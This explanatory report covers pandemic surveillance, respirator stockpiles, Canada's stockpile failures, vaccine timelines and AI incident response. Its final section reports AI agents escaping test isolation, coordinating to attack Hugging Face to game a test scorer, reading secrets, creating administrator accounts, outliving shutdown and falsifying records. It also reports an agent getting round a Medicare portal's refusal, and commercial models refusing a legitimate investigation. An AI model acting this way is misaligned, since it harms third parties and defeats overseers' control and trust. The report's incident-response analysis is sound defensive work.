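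Doctors in Wuhan first detected COVID-19 when they saw patients with pneumonia they couldn't explain. Clinics are much less useful for detecting a disease with a long delay between infection and symptoms. If infections double every three days and people see a doctor ten days after infection, then by the time the first patients arrive, about ten times as many people have been infected as when those patients caught the disease.

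Wastewater monitoring doesn't require anyone to see a doctor, because infected people shed genetic material from many pathogens into the sewers. In 2020 Jordan Peccia and colleagues measured the COVID-19 virus in sewage sludge from a treatment works serving about 200,000 people in and around New Haven, Connecticut. The signal ran six to eight days ahead of positive tests when these were counted by the date officials reported them, but at most two days ahead when they were counted by the date patients gave their samples. Most of the lead came from slow reporting, so faster test results would have gained nearly as much time.

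The United States runs a national network of wastewater monitoring sites that covers roughly 40% of the population. The network cost about $125 million in 2025, or around 90 cents per person covered, and the administration proposed cutting its annual budget to about $25 million. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has also tested wastewater from aircraft. In a 2022 trial at John F. Kennedy airport in New York, 65 of 80 samples from flights from Europe contained the COVID-19 virus. Aircraft samples can show that a disease is entering a country, but only if passengers use the toilet during the flight.

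All these programmes looked for a virus that scientists already knew. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect something that nobody thought to test for. The University of California, San Francisco, has used it since 2016 on patients with suspected infections of the brain and spinal cord. Over seven years and 4,828 samples, the test detected 63% of infections and gave a correct negative result for 99.6% of samples without one. It was more sensitive than other ways of detecting a pathogen directly.

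Finding a pathogen in sewage is hard because most of the genetic material there comes from bacteria and other harmless sources. Suppose that when one person in 1,000 is infected, one in every 100 million fragments sequenced comes from the pathogen. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments would expect to find ten from the pathogen, probably enough to investigate. At one infection in 10,000 people, it would expect only one and would find none 37% of the time. It would have to read ten billion fragments to expect ten again. Assuming sequencing costs $1,000 per billion fragments, this would raise the annual cost of daily sequencing at one site from $365,000 to $3.65 million.

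Screening and metagenomic surveillance can also miss the same pathogen, because both normally compare sequences with a database of known organisms. A pathogen unlike anything in the database might pass the supplier's check and then go unrecognised in sewage. Analysts can reduce this risk by looking for any sequence that becomes steadily more common from week to week, whether or not it resembles a known threat. Reports from clinics don't use a sequence database, which is a good reason to keep them going alongside the newer methods.

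### What ten days are worth

The benefit of more sensitive surveillance depends on how fast the disease spreads:

days gained = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the two detection levels)

If infections double every three days, a system that can detect an outbreak when one person in 10,000 is infected will detect it about ten days earlier than a system with a threshold of one in 1,000 (3 × log₂10 ≈ 10). If infections double every week, the difference is about 23 days.

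Laboratory delays reduce the warning time gained by using a more sensitive detection method. If the sensitive method can detect an outbreak in samples taken ten days earlier, but takes eight days to produce a result while the other method takes one, the gain shrinks to three days. A faster courier or a second sequencing machine may then help more than reading more genetic fragments from each sample.

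In a city of one million, the sensitive system raises the alarm when 100 people are infected, and the less sensitive one when 1,000 are. Suppose the city has 50 contact tracers working a combined 400 hours a day, and each infected person takes five hours to trace. They could trace 100 cases in just over a day. A thousand cases would take them over 12 days, during which infections would double another four times, so the tracers would never catch up.

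The calculation assumes that the city can find the infected people. A wastewater signal shows that they exist but not who they are, so the city also needs a test for the new pathogen and enough staff to use it. The early warning helps only if officials act on it. If they spend ten days debating whether the signal is real, the city is no better off than one with the less sensitive system.

London's response to poliovirus in 2022 shows how health officials can act on a surveillance signal. Between February and July, scientists found the virus in 19 sewage samples from the city, although no one there had been diagnosed with polio. They sampled more sites to see how far it had spread, and in August health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in London aged one to nine. The officials had advantages that would be missing in an engineered pandemic, including a familiar virus, a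 vaccine in stock and clinics used to giving it.

False alarms make officials slower to act. If a network sequences one sample from each of 500 sites every day, and one sample in 1,000 gives a false alarm, officials will be falsely alerted to a possible new pathogen every two days on average. They can keep responding only if the first step takes few resources, such as testing a second sample in another laboratory. A public health agency should decide in advance who orders that test, how quickly it must be done and which result triggers a wider response.

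### AI on the defenders' side

In May 2026 OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, a programme to apply its AI to defence against biological threats. The announcement is evidence only of what OpenAI intends. The programme's success could be shown, for instance, by a laboratory using the AI to identify an unknown pathogen days sooner than a similar laboratory without it, or by a treatment reaching patients earlier.

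Homeland Security News Wire lists a report in Wired on Radical Numerics, a start-up that says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Such a model could be useful in a remote clinic, at a border, or inside an offline benchtop synthesiser. Its value depends on how many dangerous sequences it misses and how many harmless ones it flags, which someone other than the company should measure.

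The Microsoft study is a better-documented case of AI helping defenders, because the researchers measured the screening tools before and after the correction. The same kind of design software that exposed the gap could have helped an attacker exploit it. The defenders benefited because they looked for it first and restricted the details until the developers had updated their tools. They will have to repeat this search as design software improves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites tests in which AI agents already did better than the median expert at getting past synthesis screening.

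### Attackers that screening cannot stop

As critics often point out, these measures would not stop a capable state. A government with its own laboratories can make DNA without ordering it from anyone, employs experts who don't need a chatbot, and could keep its work secret for years. Gronvall similarly points out that skilled individuals can alter existing organisms without ordering long pieces of synthetic DNA.

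Screening can reduce the number of people able to attack, even if AI increases it. Suppose 100 people want to cause a pandemic and five of them have the skill. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, as in Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, the number who could succeed rises to seven. If screening then stops 80% of them, between one and two remain. Even at the top of the plausible range, where AI raises the number to 13, screening would cut it to fewer than three. Apart from the two multipliers, which come from 2025 models, these figures are invented. The 80% also assumes that attackers can't easily find a supplier that doesn't screen.

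Delay is useful as well. People who have to try several suppliers, invent a convincing institution or learn to do without synthetic DNA take longer and leave more traces for the police to find, and some will give up.

Deterring states requires something other than screening. A government may decide against releasing an engineered pathogen if it expects others to identify it as the source, although the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert panel, warns that investigators are still not fully ready to do that. The government may also hold back because a contagious disease could spread back to its own population. If it attacks anyway, the outcome will depend on how early surveillance detects the disease and whether people have respirators, clean air and vaccines by then.

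## Stockpiling and protective equipment for a pandemic

A vaccine works only against the pathogen it was designed for and sometimes its close relatives, so nobody can stockpile one for an unknown disease. Respirators and air-cleaning equipment act on the airborne particles that carry a pathogen, whatever the pathogen is, so a government can buy them years ahead. They can protect the people who run hospitals and water works while scientists develop a vaccine.

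An attacker would also find respirators and clean air hard to get round. A new airborne virus might escape existing vaccines, but filters would still catch the droplets and fine particles that carry it. These measures do much less against diseases that spread by touch, contaminated water or insects.

### Four ways to clean the air people breathe

A disposable respirator, such as an N95, covers the nose and mouth with a mat of electrically charged fibres. The fibres trap at least 95% of particles of the hardest size to catch. Air can still leak in around the edges, so US workplace rules assume that a properly fitted N95 cuts the particles the wearer inhales by only 90%. An elastomeric respirator has a rubber or silicone facepiece with replaceable filters, and the wearer can clean and reuse it for years.

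Ventilation, filtration and far-ultraviolet light protect everyone in a room, including people without respirators. If an infected person gives off a pathogen at a steady rate, the amount in the air depends on how quickly clean air replaces it:

share remaining = existing air changes per hour / (existing + added air changes per hour)

A classroom with poor ventilation might get two air changes an hour. A filter unit that supplies the equivalent of four more would reduce the amount of pathogen in the air to a third (2/6).

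Far-ultraviolet lamps emit light at about 222 nanometres, which damages viruses and bacteria but hardly penetrates the outer layer of dead skin or the film of tears over the eye. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. The lamps reduced the bacteria in the air by 98.4%, as much as 184 extra air changes an hour would have, which is far more than any ordinary ventilation system provides.

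| Measure | Measured or assumed effect | Approximate cost | How long it keeps | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable respirator | Inhaled dose falls tenfold if it fits | $1 or less in bulk | About five years | Fit, and whether people keep it on |
| Elastomeric respirator | At least as good as a disposable one | $20 to $40, plus filters | Often ten years or more; less for some filters | Cleaning, comfort and muffled speech |
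| Ventilation and filtration | Four air changes added to two remove two-thirds of the pathogen | About $100 for a home-made filter unit, far more for a building's system | Years, with regular filter changes | Noise, upkeep and few trials that count infections |
| Far-ultraviolet light | 98.4% fewer airborne bacteria in a test chamber | Hundreds to thousands of dollars a lamp | Lamps wear out after thousands of hours of use | Ozone, long-term safety and few trials that count infections |

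The evidence that these measures prevent infections is weaker than the laboratory results. Loeb and colleagues (2022) assigned about 1,000 health workers to wear either N95s or surgical masks while caring for COVID-19 patients. In the N95 group, 9.3% caught the disease, compared with 10.5% in the surgical mask group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier American trial on influenza, by Radonovich and colleagues (2019), also found no benefit from N95s over surgical masks. Both trials compared two kinds of mask, and participants could catch the virus at home or on a break. The results are a reason to doubt that handing out respirators to wear for part of the day reduces infections anything like tenfold.

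Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 classrooms in the Marche region of Italy. Students in the 316 with mechanical ventilation were at least 74% less likely to catch COVID-19 at school, although the study was not randomised. On a COVID-19 ward in Cambridge, Conway Morris and colleagues (2022) found the virus in the air on all five days tested before they switched on air filters, on none of the five with the filters running, and on four of the five after they switched them off. They did not measure whether the filters reduced infections. Far-ultraviolet lamps produce a little ozone, which reacts with other chemicals indoors to form fine particles, so a room with lamps still needs ventilation.

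Respirators and air cleaning work well together because air cleaning reduces the amount of pathogen in the air and respirators reduce how much of it a person inhales. Suppose an unprotected worker has a 1% chance of infection each working day and no risk elsewhere, and that the risk falls in proportion to the dose.

| Protection at work | Chance of infection over 180 days |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
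| Respirator, worn all the time | 17% |
| Respirator, off for a tenth of the time | 29% |
| Respirator, off for a tenth of the time, in a room where air cleaning removes two-thirds of the pathogen | 11% |

Taking a respirator off to eat nearly doubles the wearer's dose. Air cleaning keeps working during the meal, so a canteen is a good place to install it first.

### How many respirators a country needs

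A country that wants to give ten million essential workers one disposable respirator a day for 180 days needs 1.8 billion respirators. If the respirators last five years in storage, the country has to replace 360 million a year to keep the stock usable, even if no pandemic comes.

A stockpile of reusable respirators would be much smaller, at about ten million plus filters. The comparison below assumes that a disposable respirator costs $1, a reusable facepiece $25 and a pair of filters $8, and that each worker uses three pairs of filters in the 180 days.

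| | Disposable | Reusable |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 1.8 billion respirators | 10 million facepieces and 30 million pairs of filters |
| Purchase cost | $1.8 billion | $490 million |
| Assumed shelf life | 5 years | 10 years for facepieces, 5 for filters |
| Average replacement cost | $360 million a year | $73 million a year |

The experience of a Pennsylvania hospital network supports the direction of this result. Chalikonda and colleagues (2020) described its switch to elastomeric respirators during the COVID-19 pandemic and estimated that they cost at most a tenth as much per month as disposable ones.

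The calculation leaves out fitting and training. If it takes 20 minutes to fit each worker and teach them to clean the respirator, ten million workers would take 3.3 million hours. If 5,000 trained fitters each saw 24 people a day, they would need 83 days, by which time the worst of the pandemic might be over. Disposable respirators also need fitting to give full protection, but many hospital staff have already had theirs fitted.

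A stock of both disposable and reusable respirators would cover the delay in fitting workers. If workers used disposable respirators until they were fitted with reusable ones, they would need about 415 million over the 83 days, starting at ten million a day and falling steadily to none. Replacing those every five years would cost $83 million a year. Adding the reusable stock brings the total to $156 million a year, less than half the cost of relying on disposable respirators alone. Fitting the most exposed workers before a pandemic would reduce the cost further.

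Shelf life affects the budget as much as price does, and the printed expiry date may be too cautious. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health tested nearly 4,000 respirators from ten stockpiles, many of them past that date, and about 98% still met its filtration and breathing standards. If disposable respirators lasted ten years, the country would have to replace only 180 million a year. But straps and nose foam also age, and a respirator that filters well may no longer seal against the face.

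### Canada's stockpile before and after COVID-19

Within about six years, Canada ran short of protective equipment in a crisis and then threw away a large surplus. The Public Health Agency of Canada manages federal warehouses that back up the provinces' own supplies. The agency's internal audits found problems with the stockpile in 2010 and 2013, and the House of Commons' *PACP Committee Report* records that the agency never fully dealt with them. The agency had no rationale for the quantities it held, and some of its inventory records were wrong.

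The agency also let equipment expire without replacing it. In 2019 it closed a warehouse in Regina and threw out about two million N95 respirators that it had bought in 2009 and that had expired in 2014. COVID-19 reached Canada a few months later. According to CJME, the agency took weeks to get the provinces what they needed when demand surged. By May 2021 the government had spent more than C$7 billion on medical devices and protective equipment, while most of the world was trying to buy the same things.

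The agency then kept far more than it could use. The government bought over four billion items during the pandemic and distributed more than two billion before demand fell, according to its reply to a member of parliament, which Rebel News' *Ottawa still warehousing 21 million pieces of expired pandemic PPE* reports. Karen Hogan, Canada's auditor general, examined what became of the rest in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Public Health Emergency Stockpile* (2026), and concluded that the agency had not managed the stockpile effectively. Rebel News' *Public Health Agency wrote off $331 million in supplies*, an article in a conservative outlet critical of the government, reproduces these figures from her inventory table:

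| Item | Held | Target | Stock compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 162.5 million | 6 million | 27 times |
| Gloves | 942 million | 94 million | 10 times |
| Surgical masks | 208 million | 32 million | 6.5 times |
| Ventilators | 10,679 | 1,060 | 10 times |
| Face shields | 1,200 | 1 million | About one-thousandth |

In the year to March 2026, the agency wrote off C$331 million of expired or damaged supplies, about a quarter of the stockpile's value, and distributed C$27 million. CityNews' *Ottawa says it lost $2M from emergency drug stockpile after freezer malfunction* (2026) reports the same write-off. It also reports Hogan's office's confirmation that the total included drugs worth C$20 million and C$2 million lost in two freezer failures. The agency had known since 2022 that its freezers lacked space, maintenance and proper temperature monitoring.

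Most of the loss came from expired protective equipment. The government counted about 21 million expired items at the end of January 2026, and Hogan counted about 84 million two months later. The two counts may not cover the same things, but equipment bought in a rush also expires at around the same time. Hogan projected that about 75% of the protective equipment would expire by March 2027.

It is less clear that 162.5 million respirators were too many. If two million health workers used one a day, the target of six million would last three days and the actual stock would last 81 days. The provinces hold supplies too, so the federal target doesn't have to cover everyone, but someone has to work out what it should cover. The agency had no needs assessment for 80% of its medical equipment, according to Rebel News' *Liberal MP shrugs as PHAC writes off $331 million*. Without one, nobody can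 tell whether the agency bought too many respirators or set the target too low.

Either way, it needed a plan for using them before they expired. If it had bought the 162.5 million evenly over five years, it would have had 32.5 million a year to pass on to hospitals while they were still good. The agency listed 14 corrective actions in 2024 and had completed five by March 2026. Its president, Nancy Hamzawi, accepted Hogan's findings and told a parliamentary committee that clearing the surplus would continue into 2027–28.

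The same agency repeated the mistake with vaccines against bird flu. According to Narcity's *Auditor general reports on avian flu vaccines, First Nations funding* (2026), it bought 500,000 doses in 2024 without analysing how many it might need. Six months later it worked out that people at risk would need 300,000 and decided to keep the other 200,000 in reserve, then bought another 370,000 as a precaution. The vaccines expired in February 2026 with about 95% unused. Some waste is unavoidable when preparing for a disease that may never spread among people, but these doses all expired together, which ended the whole reserve at once.

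### Alternatives to a full warehouse

The cheapest way to keep a stock fresh is to use it. Hospitals take the oldest respirators from the reserve for everyday work, and new ones replace them. Ordinary demand limits how large such a reserve can be:

largest rotating stock = normal yearly use × years of shelf life before hospitals take delivery

Suppose hospitals normally use 20 million respirators a year and want at least one year of the five-year shelf life left on each. Rotation can then keep 80 million fresh. To rotate the 1.8 billion in the sizing example, hospitals would have to use 450 million a year.

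Finland has made rotation a legal duty for medicines. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must hold between three and ten months' normal use of the drugs on an official list. They sell or use these stocks in the ordinary course of business, so few should expire. The state also keeps its own reserves. In March 2020, while other countries were searching for masks, it could send hospitals protective equipment from stores built up over decades. Those stores didn't last, and Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency then agreed to pay about €10 million for masks that proved unsuitable for hospitals. Its head resigned. The reserve had given the agency a few extra weeks, but the agency still had to compete for supplies while buyers were panicking.

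Rotation can't work for a product that nobody uses in normal times. The US Strategic National Stockpile holds many medicines that are not commercially available, according to ASPR's *Inventory Overview*. Between 2015 and 2021, the US government committed nearly $5 billion to buy medical supplies unrelated to COVID-19, mostly for anthrax and smallpox, according to HSToday's *GAO*. For drugs that have a market, the government can pay the supplier to hold the reserve and sell the oldest stock to its other customers. The Congressional Research Service (2023) lists this vendor-managed inventory separately from stock the government manages itself.

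For the rest, testing can replace the printed expiry date. The US military and the Food and Drug Administration have tested stored drugs for decades. Lyon and colleagues (2006) found that 88% of about 3,000 batches could safely be kept past their expiry date, for an average of five and a half years. Canada instead destroys expired protective equipment. In a parliamentary transcript published by the Government of Canada, Hamzawi said the agency can't send out medical devices once they expire. A testing programme would also have cost money, but perhaps much less than C$331 million a year.

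Paying for spare factory capacity avoids the problem of stock expiring. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the American manufacturer 3M installed extra respirator machinery and left it idle. When COVID-19 appeared, the company doubled its worldwide output to about 100 million respirators a month within roughly two months. That is about a third of the 300 million a month that the ten million workers in the example need.

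Factories and stockpiles therefore work best together. If a country could bring its factories up to ten million respirators a day within 60 days, its stock would have to last only those 60 days, and 600 million would be enough. Ten days' earlier warning would reduce the stock needed by another 100 million, if the government placed the orders at once. The factories should be in the country itself or in one that will keep exporting. In April 2020 the US government asked 3M to stop sending respirators to Canada. The company resisted and the two sides reached an agreement, but Canada could not have counted on that.

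An idle factory can lose skilled staff, and those who stay can fall out of practice. From 2012 the United States paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep a plant in Baltimore ready for emergencies. In 2021 workers there contaminated one COVID-19 vaccine with an ingredient of another, and congressional investigators reported that quality failures had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses. A North Carolina plant in the same programme has done better. It makes seasonal flu vaccine every year, which keeps its staff in practice, and it has helped supply the US government with bird flu vaccine.

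Governments can also store drug ingredients. A US order of August 2025, described in ASHRM's *Administration orders six-month stockpile of ingredients for domestic drug supply*, calls for a six-month reserve of ingredients for 26 critical drugs. Ingredients often keep longer than finished medicines, and one ingredient may go into several products. However, they are useless without a working factory to turn them into medicine.

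Advance purchase contracts give a manufacturer a reason to keep that factory open, but a badly designed contract can refill the warehouse with more stock than is needed. In 2020 Canada signed a ten-year deal with the Montreal company Medicom for about 20 million N95 respirators a year. Because the respirators have a five-year shelf life, those deliveries alone would sustain a stock of 100 million, nearly 17 times the agency's target. The government could instead have paid for the right to order a large quantity at short notice, and taken only as many each year as hospitals would use. The United Kingdom has this kind of contract with the vaccine maker CSL Seqirus, reserving more than 100 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine if a pandemic begins.

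### Vaccines within 100 days

The flu contract works because the company already knows how to make flu vaccine. For an unfamiliar disease, someone has to design and test the vaccine first. The UK authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, far faster than for any earlier vaccine. In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat.

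Most of the time saved would have to come from work done beforehand. Scientists would develop prototype vaccines for each family of viruses that infects people, so that they could adapt one when a new member of the family appeared. Researchers and regulators would agree on trial designs in advance, and factories would practise making the prototypes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, pays for much of this research.

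If the target were met, a country would have a vaccine ready for its first authorisation and for large-scale production, but few people would have been vaccinated. In the sizing example, a 180-day supply of respirators would then leave 80 days to make and give the doses. If the vaccine took as long as the first COVID-19 vaccine did, the respirators would run out almost five months before it was authorised.

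### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

In May 2026 officials declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, which causes Ebola disease, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency soon afterwards. The licensed vaccine Ervebo protects against a related virus, but none existed for Bundibugyo. The virus spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so air cleaning would have done little. The outbreak was natural, but it shows how quickly the world can produce a vaccine for a virus from a well-studied family.

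The hundredth day fell in August or early September. Moderna's vaccine began its first safety trial in Canada in August, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak*. In October researchers in Congo began Tumaini, a trial designed to compare how well several vaccines prevent the disease. They started with Ervebo because laboratory and animal tests suggested it might give some protection against Bundibugyo.

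The first vaccine designed for the virus, from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, joined Tumaini on 30 November, at least 183 days after the outbreak was declared. By then Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, as allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* reports, and the disease had spread to Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria. WHO expects results from the vaccine trial in early 2027.

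Two vaccine candidates in about six months is fast by historical standards, but it missed the target by a wide margin, even though scientists had known about the virus since 2007. Bundibugyo had caused only two recorded outbreaks before 2026, so companies had little prospect of selling a vaccine, and no public body had paid to take one through early trials and store the doses.

A small store of unlicensed vaccine helped Uganda quickly start a trial against another relative, Sudan virus. After an outbreak in 2022, researchers kept a trial plan, trained teams and candidate doses in the country. When the virus returned in January 2025, they began vaccinating contacts of the first patient four days after officials confirmed the outbreak, according to El Balad's *أوغندا ومنظمة الصحة العالمية تطلقان أول تجربة لقاح ضد فيروس الإيبولا*. The outbreak ended after 14 known cases, too few to determine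 whether the vaccine worked. But if the virus had spread as Bundibugyo later did, the trial would have been running from the first week. A few thousand doses of a candidate vaccine for each dangerous virus would cost much less than a full stockpile and would remove months of delay.

Having doses doesn't guarantee that researchers can use them well. Tumaini relies on ring vaccination, in which health workers find and vaccinate each patient's contacts. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports that new cases were still appearing among people whom nobody was monitoring as contacts, and who therefore fell outside every ring. Libnanews' *Ebola : l’Ouganda lance un essai de vaccin à ARN messager* reports that WHO had verified at least 94 attacks on health care in the country since the emergency began. Some areas were also hard to reach safely.

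Drugs can be more flexible than vaccines. A trial of treatments for Bundibugyo, a type of Ebola, began in July, three months before the vaccine trial, partly because some of the candidates already existed. One of them, remdesivir, interferes with how many viruses copy their genetic material, so a government could store it before knowing which virus will appear. Another trial is testing whether a related pill, obeldesivir, prevents the disease in people who take it soon after exposure. allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* reports that WHO expected the first treatment results within months. Until they arrive, a government that stockpiles either drug against Bundibugyo risks buying one that doesn't work.

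If any of the vaccines or drugs works, health workers will get it first, so they can care for patients more safely. Doctors Without Borders has asked manufacturers to produce enough vaccine for large outbreaks and to charge no more than their costs plus a reasonable profit.

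## Containing an incident and restoring service

People responding to an AI incident have to find out which system is doing the damage, just as doctors responding to an outbreak need to know which virus is spreading. Responders may have only hours, because agents act fast and keep working at night. The response has seven steps.

| Step | Who should have authority | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
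| Notice the problem | Anyone on call, who can declare an incident without permission | Monitoring of every system that agents use, including tests |
| Identify the system responsible | Security staff at the affected organisation and at the developer | Records that link each action to a particular agent |
| Cut its access | The person on call, without first asking the team that runs the agent | A tested way to stop every copy and replace stolen passwords |
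| Tell those affected | A named executive, with a deadline | Up-to-date contacts at other organisations |
| Preserve records | Security staff, with outside investigators in serious cases | Copies that the agents can't alter |
| Restore from a clean copy | The owner of the damaged system | An offline copy older than the intrusion |
| Decide when to resume | Someone outside the team that wants to restart | Written conditions for restarting |

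Wiping a computer removes an intruder but also destroys evidence, so responders should copy the records before they rebuild anything.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to try to exploit it. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It relied mainly on isolation, which should have kept the agents away from the internet and from one another.

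Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

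OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the server workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private collections of code. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

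| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, rebuild it and restart the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
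| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
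| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Several safeguards failed. The network controls did not keep the agents off the internet. The agents could find one another because they all got software through the same internal service. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on its staff's use of coding agents and did not cover these tests. Staff investigated the early alerts, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were.

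OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring in response to this breach, so the claim is weak evidence about how well the monitor would catch a different incident.

### How long it lasted

Published figures for the length of the attack range from a weekend to about four days, mostly because they measure different things. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) used Hugging Face's early description of activity "over a weekend" (11 and 12 July were a Saturday and Sunday). skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's later estimate of roughly two and a half days inside its systems. OpenAI's records fit this estimate, since they show the agents first extracting confidential data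 early on 11 July.

SANS's *SEC536*, a training course description, puts the length of the incident at about four days. This is close to the period covered by the actions that Hugging Face recovered, from 9 to 13 July. This period is best summarised as about two days of the agents' preparation on other companies' systems, followed by two and a half days inside Hugging Face.

### Working out whose agents they were

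Hugging Face noticed the breach first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts connected several suspicious signals. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

It took seven days after Hugging Face cut off the agents to identify their developer. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Once the companies compared records, they made the match within a day. OpenAI made its public statement five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,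 companies say*.

A developer could shorten this step by giving its test agents an identifier that outsiders can look up, and by staffing a contact point for questions about suspicious activity. An agent could remove the identifier to hide, but most of the agents in this case were trying to fool an automated scorer, not a person.

When investigating an attack, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords from leaving the company. Organisations that expect to investigate an attack should choose and test a model they can run themselves in advance.

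### Slower responses to other breaches

The Australian government learned of a smaller breach much later. The breach involved a government portal that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026 the portal refused some information to an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine. The agent got round the refusal and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

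OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing past agent activity, partly in response to the Hugging Face attack. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Kıbrıs Genç TV's *OpenAI Avustralya hükümetinin web sitesini hackledi* reports that the message went to a general email address, which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called unacceptable. Services Australia informed the national cyber security centre five days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra too.

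OpenAI told the government about the breach 84 days after it happened. It took 44 to 74 days to discover the breach, depending on when in August it did so, and another 10 to 40 to report it. A strict notification deadline would therefore have removed less than half of the delay. The government had not noticed the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will examine why.

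The portal's design limited the harm. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it was separate from other Medicare systems and held aggregated statistics rather than patient records. The minister responsible has asked for the data to be moved from this old system to the government's newer, better-protected site.

Anthropic disclosed similar breaches on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

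| Incident | Access began | Developer disclosed it | Delay | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | 9 days | Hugging Face detected the agents and cut them off |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to Services Australia | 84 days | The portal was separate and held no patient records |
| Anthropic's tests | April, for the earliest | 30 July, to the public | At least 91 days for the earliest | Unclear |

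Hugging Face was also lucky. Many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running around the start of 12 July, a day before Hugging Face cut the rest off. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why those agents stopped.

### The hours after an alert

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to security tools, and created an administrator account on an internal system.

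OpenAI has since said it expects the people on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from its chain-of-thought monitors is false. Even if the notification had taken another half-hour to arrive, a similar rule would have stopped the agents by 13:03 on 19 July, an hour and 40 minutes before they read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

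On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the rule, they would now need evidence that it was safe to continue. This will interrupt some harmless work, but for a test that usually means losing a few hours, a small loss compared with a breach.

Stopping the agents completely took much longer than stopping the first tests. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and closed 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the research model, but on 29 July it found another still running. A developer therefore needs an up-to-date list of where each version of a model is running and a way to stop them all from one place. OpenAI is building tools for this.

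OpenAI also plans to state more clearly who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Its staff had noticed serious warning signs more than once before the attack, so clearer rules about who could act might have helped more than another detector.

### Keeping records that investigators can trust

Agents may falsify records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%). The examples they saw were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning showed that they meant to deceive the test's scorer. But better-hidden changes might have escaped notice. Records are more reliable if a separate system stores them as the agents work and the agents have no permission to change that system.

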